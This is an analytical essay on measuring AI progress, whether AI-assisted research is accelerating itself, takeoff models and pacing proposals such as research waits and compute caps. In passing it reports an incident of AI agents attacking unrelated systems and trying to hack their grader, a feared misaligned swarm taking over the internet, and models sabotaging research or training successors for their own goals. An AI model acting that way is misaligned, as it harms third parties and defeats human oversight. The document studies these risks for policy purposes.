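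This matters for reading the project's July 2026 update, which put the overall pace at about 75% on a preliminary analysis. Both scores are averages since April 2025. They imply that the world covered about 5.9 months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025, and about 11.3 months in the fifteen months to July 2026. The difference is 5.4 months of scenario progress in the latest six months, or 90% of the scenario's pace. This is a rough calculation from rounded scores, but it suggests that the average understates recent progress.

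The score also depends on a clear forecast for comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their originally published curve, which contained an error. Forecasters who want to be judged on pace should publish the numbers behind their curves in advance.

### Faster but weaker indicators

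Waiting for several frontier models takes months, but developers can survey their staff about how much AI helps as soon as a new model is in use. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that such a survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR asked for other evidence that would give earlier notice of progress.

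A controlled trial that compares people working with and without AI is more rigorous, but AI has become too useful for the comparison to work well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more programmers declined to take part in METR's second trial because they did not want to work without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people most likely to benefit, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

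Companies can count every day how much code their engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Revenue is harder to inflate, because customers have to pay. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 8 in early 2026. But a total can accelerate even when none of its parts do, as in the earlier example of an economy with a fast-growing AI sector. Todd thought something like this was happening as Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year, caught up with OpenAI's, which had been growing three- to fourfold.

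Todd also watches the price of computing power, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months that spring. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. But a chip shortage would also raise prices, even if capabilities were growing no faster.

| Indicator | What it measures | How soon it would reveal a change of slope | What could mislead |
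|---|---|---|---|
| ECI or AECI | Combined benchmark scores | After two or three frontier models; sooner with access to unreleased ones | Benchmark tuning, one unusually large model, a company catching up |
| Time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | After several models, if the test has long enough tasks | Few long tasks; different trends at 50% and 80% success |
| Horizon on companies' own work (Naam) | Length of real task that AI completes | Within months, if companies publish it regularly | Changes in the work that staff give to AI |
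| Pace score (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | Progress compared with a detailed forecast | After six months to a year | Late starts, averages that hide recent change, errors in the forecast |
| Staff surveys (METR) | How much staff think AI helps them | Within weeks of a new model | Small samples, leading questions, overestimates |
| Controlled trials (Becker and colleagues) | Time saved on particular tasks | After months of recruitment and testing | People who refuse to work without AI; several agents running at once |
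| Code per engineer (Anthropic) | Quantity of code | Within a quarter | Longer or lower-quality code |
| Revenue (Todd) | What customers pay for AI | After two or more quarters | Shifts in market share, limited computing power |
| Price of computing power (Todd) | Demand for chips relative to supply | Within weeks, but only indirectly | Chip shortages |

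## Whether AI-assisted research is steepening the curve

Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast since late 2025 as they did before, at least on well-specified tasks. How long that lasts depends on the cause. If the cause is one new training method, growth should return to its old rate once the gains from that method run out. If AI is speeding up AI research, the resulting better AI may speed it up further, and there could be less time to respond to each advance than to the one before.

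### When the loop compounds and when it fades

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, but they find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. This feedback loop speeds up growth only if the help from AI increases faster than the difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and L the amount of research effort. Then

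dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where λ is how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of L^λ ÷ A^β. If effort stays constant, this rate falls as A rises. Keeping it steady requires more and more effort, and each doubling of effort pays for λ/β doublings of efficiency. That ratio measures the *returns to research effort*.

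If AI does all the research and its effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). This rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning that each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. With lower returns, growth slows even though humans do none of the research. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

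People still do part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also give a more general condition. An *elasticity* is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The total elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to algorithmic efficiency is

a + b × c

where a is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, b is the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress, and c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is greater than 1. With invented values of 0.4 for a and 1 for c, the total is 0.8 when b is 0.4, and 1.2 when b is 0.8.

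The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first one takes a year and the total elasticity never changes.

| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Something such as chips, data or useful experiments would run out first, and the elasticity would fall.

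The condition assumes that staff and computing power stay constant, but at real companies both are growing. AI can therefore steepen the capability curve while the total elasticity is still below 1, and long before it automates all research. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the ECI raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. That is well below the threshold: over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. But the estimate dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and there was already ample evidence that the 9% figure was rising.

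### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of Anthropic's current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra notes that METR's reasons are among the material Anthropic redacted.

The 80% applies only to the present, so the speedup may have had two causes in succession. Anthropic could have sped up in late 2025 because it caught up with OpenAI in reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggested, and then kept up that pace because AI had begun to help. The two would look like one change of slope on a chart, but only the AI contribution could compound.

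If the pace of progress has doubled, and AI accounts for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has sped progress up by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. With METR's low and high figures for the overall speedup, 1.3 and 3, the same 80% share would give factors of 1.2 and 2.4.

Attribution also matters in practice because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic crosses its policy threshold only if progress doubles and the company can plausibly attribute the doubling to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has.

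Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the compute used for experiments is separate. Allowing for a matching increase in experiment compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

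The calculation uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which would mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.4.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If the company bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still partly responsible. The distinction between AI's direct help and extra compute matters more for forecasting, because a company can have every employee using a better model within days, but it has to buy more chips or take them from customers. If half of the acceleration depends on extra chips, it will be harder to sustain.

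### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate the *labour uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of Anthropic's researchers.

Effective compute grows with both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

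Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra compute, two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour.

Finally, faster research uses up easy ideas faster. Suppose a company used to need 50% more research effort each year to keep its algorithms improving at a steady pace, and then moves at two and a half times that pace for six months. It uses up 15 months' worth of ideas. Its normal growth in staff and compute compensates for six of those months, and AI has to compensate for the other nine. The labour uplift it needs from AI to keep up this pace rises from 6.25 times to about 11.5 times, and would reach 21 times after another six months. Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate a current uplift of perhaps ten times, but calls the figure very uncertain.

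Cotra compares a tenfold increase to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done. Anthropic probably could not have matched it with any number of new hires.

Each of these steps magnifies errors in the previous one. The next table shows the equal-halves version of the calculation applied to METR's figures, with all of the acceleration attributed to AI and diminishing returns left out.

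| Overall speed-up | Where it comes from | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest of METR's analysis choices | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | Main estimate | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | Highest of METR's analysis choices | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The required labour uplift also depends on the weight given to labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, doubling or tripling algorithmic progress takes 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes 10 to 39 times. Extra experiment compute reduces the labour needed. In Cotra's equal-weights version, each doubling of compute beyond its old trend halves the required uplift. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic scaled up its experiments, a tenfold labour uplift is probably too high an estimate.

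The calculation also assumes that AECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If Anthropic got better at the kinds of tasks in the index without a matching gain in general efficiency, the calculation would overstate its researchers' progress.

Cotra notes that the tenfold result is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the inputs are so uncertain that the calculation could have matched a reported fourfold or twentyfold uplift almost as easily.

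A modest rise in overall progress seems to require a larger rise in labour, unless extra experiment compute caused most of the progress. Researchers can therefore feel much faster while the company's progress barely changes. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI had made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives much the same answer. If engineering is half of research work, a speed-up of 1.6 raises total labour by a factor of about 1.26, and 1.26^0.55 is 1.14.

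### Indicators from inside the companies

Companies can also track automation by looking at the research work itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for this. It argues that benchmarks are inadequate because most test software engineering, not the choice of research ideas, and because an AI that scores well may not make a real team any faster.

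Several of their measures track how far automation has gone, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how a company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. These are fairly easy to collect. Others track oversight, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often they subvert controls. The most laborious measure is a retrospective study of which errors got past reviewers.

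Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. A company that lets AI make more important decisions may have good reason to trust it, but if defects in AI-written research are rising at the same time, something is wrong. They also recommend comparing safety research with capabilities research, since AI might speed up one more than the other. Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute from public sources. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments for more sensitive figures.

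The best-known public indicator is code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code per engineer implies about research as a whole, though some colleagues disagree with the result. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is

8^0.5 = 2.83

The answer hardly depends on whether extra code can substitute for other work, and stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks, so an eightfold rise in output means that AI has made coding far more than eight times as fast, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more hours coding, so the same rise in output implies a smaller speed-up per hour.

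The estimate is much more sensitive to how valuable the code is. AI may help most with low-stakes code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be wordier. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, real output is 4.4 times what it was and the uplift is about 2. Staff may also be writing tools that are fun to make but barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Under Greenblatt's formula, that makes research 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of about 3.5.

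A more direct indicator is the share of research that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Claude models supplied the ratings, so the estimate would be too high if they overrated Claude's work.

The share alone is also weak evidence of speed. If AI did 26% of the old work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because some of the work Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of the same data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year.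 But the share can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

Anthropic's staff report a larger uplift than Kwa estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects the true figure was somewhat lower. If Greenblatt's formula is roughly right, it must have been lower, because four times the labour would make research 2.1 times as fast, and the company stated the next month that AI's effect was "well short" of a doubling.

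People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. METR's 2025 trial found that programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa notes that inexperience with AI partly explains that result, so it doesn't apply directly to Anthropic. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should run the surveys in the same way at every company and include managers. Independent surveys might also show whether the bias stays the same from one survey to the next. If it does, a rise in the reported gain from four times to twelve would still be informative, even if both numbers were too high.

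### How one measurement moved a forecast

The AI Futures Project had published a forecast less than three months before METR's report. In November, Lifland and colleagues compared that forecast with their estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, the most aggressive one, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. The 1.7 estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although the world had been behind that scenario on most other measures. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

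The group's main milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Everyone in the group now expects it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

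Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast, the milestone is 20 months away, and at 1.7 times it is 14. If the multiplier starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, the milestone is only about ten months away. The date therefore depends on both the current rate of progress and how quickly that rate is rising, and a single measurement gives only the current rate.

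Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of supplying the second.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
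| Keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

In the last method, the forecasters discard the great majority of simulations and examine what happens next in the rest. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the remaining simulations had been accelerating more gently.

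Filtering a model in this way is a problem because, when something happens that the model gave a very low probability, the model may be wrong, and the few runs that match could be right for the wrong reasons. The researchers looked for the fault but could not settle on one. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but most leave out any further speed-up from automation, and all extrapolate from a short record.

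The methods also share much of their evidence, so their five similar dates are weaker support than they appear. If the 1.7 turned out to be 1.3, at least two of the methods would give later dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

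### Scarce experiments and slow judgement

Testing ideas can require large experiments, which AI can't run without chips. In Greenblatt's formula, more labour always helps, even if compute stays fixed, but other formulas limit how much it can help. If half of the work in finding a better algorithm is running experiments that AI can't speed up, the formula for the slowest step, used earlier for drug development, applies.

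| Labour uplift | Progress if labour and compute can partly replace each other | Progress if experiments are a fixed half of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2 times |

In the right-hand column, going from ten times the labour to a hundred times adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues list the same risk for the compute used to run AI researchers and for high-quality data.

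The evidence so far suggests that the ceiling is not this low. If Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, the company has already passed it, unless it also expanded its experiments, which Tadepalli believes it did. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Experiment compute is also growing. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies research progress by 1.6 even if labour doesn't change.

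Research judgement may be harder to train than coding skill. An AI can practise making code run faster because a computer measures the result, but no comparable measure exists for deciding which research problem is worth a year of work. Anthropic tests coding skill by giving each new model the same small training program to speed up. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

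ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, builds this difference into a model that adapts the AI Futures Project's. Research there has three stages. Researchers test ideas in small experiments, run the best one at full scale, and hope that the better score reflects something of real value. *Transfer* is how much of the small-scale gain survives at full scale. *Validity* is how much of the measured gain is real. Companies learn about transfer every time they scale something up, so AI can improve at judging it. Validity is much harder to check, because it may take months of use outside the laboratory to show that a model had merely got better at the test.

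In the AI Futures model, research judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for transfer but lowers it to half a standard deviation for validity. AI that can outperform top human experts at almost everything then arrives in February 2029. If validity also improves at three standard deviations, it arrives twenty months earlier, in June 2027.

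Nobody has measured the half standard deviation, and the evidence on judgement is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview five months later, a real improvement. But the company chose moments when the researcher had erred, so 51% did not mean parity. The outcome of each session also soon showed who was right, which makes the task closer to judging transfer than judging validity.

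In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

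Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and seldom from brilliant choices of direction. Claude does this kind of work well, and people could keep setting the direction while each of them steered far more work than before. That seems right for the next stretch of progress, but not if people became the slowest step. Anthropic itself expects human review to limit AI development if reviewers can't keep up with the code.

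If AI's research judgement improves slowly, there would be more time to respond to new capabilities, but this wouldn't protect against every danger. An AI with poor research judgement could still be very good at breaking into computers, because it can check for itself whether an attack worked.

### A shallow slope before a steep one

If the loop does compound, the early part of the curve will look undramatic. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, provides a worked case. Takeoff there starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. An index F measures progress between the two, from 0 to 1, and rises at a speed of

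dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)

where θ is a constant. Total compute doubles every six months and research gets a fixed share of it, so its square root doubles every year. The factor 10^F represents help from AI, which makes research ten times as productive at the end of takeoff as at the start. Gan sets the total length at 18 months, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project. F reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and covers the other half in the last three.

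One can use Gan's equation to work out what a planner would conclude at each date if they assumed growth would continue at its current rate.

| Months since takeoff began | Share of the index covered | Time left at the current slope | Actual time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 81 months | 18 months |
| 6 | 10% | 41 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 29% | 15 months | 6 months |
| 15 | 49% | 5.6 months | 3 months |

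A government that needed a year to put a safeguard in place would think at month 12 that it had time to spare, but it would be six months late. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the index, so the safeguard would be missing when people needed it most.

Gan describes these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate. The steep ending follows largely from the assumption that AI makes research ten times as productive. If AI only doubled productivity over the same 18 months, F would reach halfway after 12.6 months. With no help from AI, F would reach halfway after 11.2 months, still later than the 9-month midpoint because compute is growing anyway. As with any index, "halfway" and the planner's estimates depend on the units, but the 18 months do not.

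The planner could have avoided most of the mistake by measuring acceleration. In Gan's model, the slope rises from 1.2% of the index a month to 4.9% over the first twelve months. Growing compute and more productive research each double it.

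## Whether the growth rate can be deliberately lowered

A developer or a government can postpone AI capabilities without slowing their growth. If all AI development stopped for six weeks and then resumed at its old pace, every later capability would arrive six weeks late, but the time between any two of them would stay the same. If capabilities instead grew half as fast, that time would double.

The next table assumes that, without intervention, AI would reach the warning level in six months and the dangerous level a year later.

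| Intervention | Warning level | Dangerous level | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Six-week stop before the warning | Month 7.4 | Month 19.4 | 12 months |
| Six-week stop after the warning | Month 6 | Month 19.4 | 13.4 months |
| Growth rate halved from now | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 months |
| Growth rate halved at the warning | Month 6 | Month 30 | 24 months |

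A stop gives people six more weeks, which they can use to build a head start if the stop comes before the warning or to respond if it comes after. Delays are therefore useful, but a stop after the warning would have to last a year to help as much as halving the growth rate. The table also assumes that growth doesn't surge when development resumes.

### Two meanings of "pacing"

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter made "pacing" a common word in AI policy, but people use it to mean either a delay or a slowdown.

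*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a stated capability level. A one-year delay would count as pacing under this definition even if capabilities then grew as fast as before. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and compares it to "flattening the curve". The definitions overlap if officials set dates for several capability levels, because the time between two levels determines the average growth rate between them.

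In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive also calls for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). The September essay gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

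The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In effect, the incident was a warning, and the 6 to 12 months was an estimate of the response window. Halving the growth rate would extend that window to 12 to 24 months, while a six-week stop would extend it to about 7 to 13 months.

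### A threshold that is itself a rate

Most of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are levels, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The threshold for automated AI research also includes a growth rate. AI crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically.

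The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold annually. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. This definition therefore measures progress on a logarithmic scale, which removes much of the ambiguity about what counts as acceleration.

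This threshold could trigger late, because by the time the rate of progress has doubled, a two-year window has shrunk to one year. Anthropic can act earlier if it expects a doubling, and it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

In August the company reported that it had not crossed the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it, even though the risk of catastrophe was low. This is possible because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, before the danger arises.

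Crossing the threshold does not automatically slow development. Anthropic recommends that any developer that crosses it make a strong argument that its AI will not cause a catastrophe, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. It commits to delaying development as needed only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. An earlier version of the policy included a pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

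### Waiting before AI improves its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

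In a simplified example, a developer could build its next model in four months using its newest model, or in eight months using the previous one. If it waits two months before using the newest model, it does one month's worth of work with the older model, then needs three more months with the new one. Each generation takes five months instead of four. If AI later becomes good enough to build a successor in one month, the same wait doubles the time to two months. A fixed wait therefore slows progress proportionally more when the feedback loop is faster. A two-week wait would add only about a week to each generation.

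Lifland reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. A 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if a developer kept it up throughout takeoff, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

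The later milestone moves further than the earlier one, which indicates a slowdown, because a pure delay would move both by the same amount. Subtracting the estimates suggests that the longer wait adds roughly one and a half to three months between the two milestones, and the shorter wait adds about two weeks. These differences are rough because the estimates are medians of wide distributions.

These estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Under Amodei's wording, a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland and colleagues suggest instead that developers be allowed to use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. This rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research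 or train its successor to serve its own goals.

### Six weeks that become two or three days

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lifland's median estimate is that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

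The estimate of two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, is so small because the rest of the company's research continues. Staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding better algorithms, preparing data and running experiments. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, they improve by about 13% in six weeks, so a run delayed from November to January gets more out of the same chips. The next model arrives late but is better, and later models depend mostly on research that continued during the delay.

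The delay can still help, because Anthropic can use the time to improve security before it has a more capable model to protect. This shortens its response time rather than lengthening the window. But a six-week delay to one training run is a poor measure of how much AI progress has slowed.

### Capping research compute

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean propose capping it at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of an uncapped company, capability research takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%.

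How a cap would change the curve depends on when its effects are strongest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reuses the takeoff equation described earlier, which gives a rough idea of the change. In Gan's calibration, a company normally spends half its compute on research.

| Share of compute for capability research | First half of takeoff | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
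| 15% | 21.9 months | 3.5 months | 25.4 months |

The cap adds almost seven months to the first half but less than three weeks to the second. By the halfway point, the developer owns so many more chips that 15% of them is about two thirds of the number it would have used at the same capability level without a cap. In this model, a fixed percentage cap therefore mostly delays the later, more dangerous capabilities rather than slowing growth once the developer reaches them. To keep growth slow, officials would have to tighten the cap as chips accumulate and AI becomes more useful for research.

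Lifland and colleagues suggest adjustable limits of this kind. Companies would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, such as 70% to serving customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. A government would track capabilities with a measure such as the ECI and change the percentages in response. Their simplest option is a temporary ban on any improvement to frontier models. Their most ambitious is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

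The next table compares the main measures.

| Measure | What it changes directly | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | When a new model can help with research | 2 months' delay to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | The same | 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | When one training run starts | 2 to 3 days' delay to dangerous capabilities |
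| 15% compute cap | Resources for capability research | 1 year's delay to an intelligence explosion |
| Embedded evaluators | What outsiders know, and how soon | No direct slowdown |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators can reduce response time by reporting problems early, and they can check whether a company is keeping to a wait or a cap. Anthropic has begun working with some.

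Leicht worries that even embedded evaluators might struggle to keep up if AI builds new generations very quickly. If so, a slowdown would make the evaluators more useful, and they would make it easier to enforce.

### The lead over China

The most common objection to a deliberate slowdown is that Chinese companies would catch up while American ones slowed down. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing frontier development in the US would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

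Gan works out how much protection this gives. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, so it helps the follower less as the gap shrinks. Let *u* be the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, and its own research runs at a constant speed,

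catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With very little diffusion, the ratio is close to 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. When *u* is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and the same lead lasts a year. Gan takes the six-month lead and one-year catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. These figures are judgements about a scenario, and the model shows what they imply about diffusion but doesn't confirm them.

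A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's calibration, that takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, so a company under a 15% cap would keep its lead. The lead would still shrink, leaving less room for a pause later.

But when the follower keeps racing in Gan's model, limiting monthly risk or banning the use of recent models for research lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe and *raises* the global chance. Both measures slow the leader most in the later stages, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. This complicates the case for waiting periods, because slowing the later stages also gives people more time to respond to the most dangerous capabilities.

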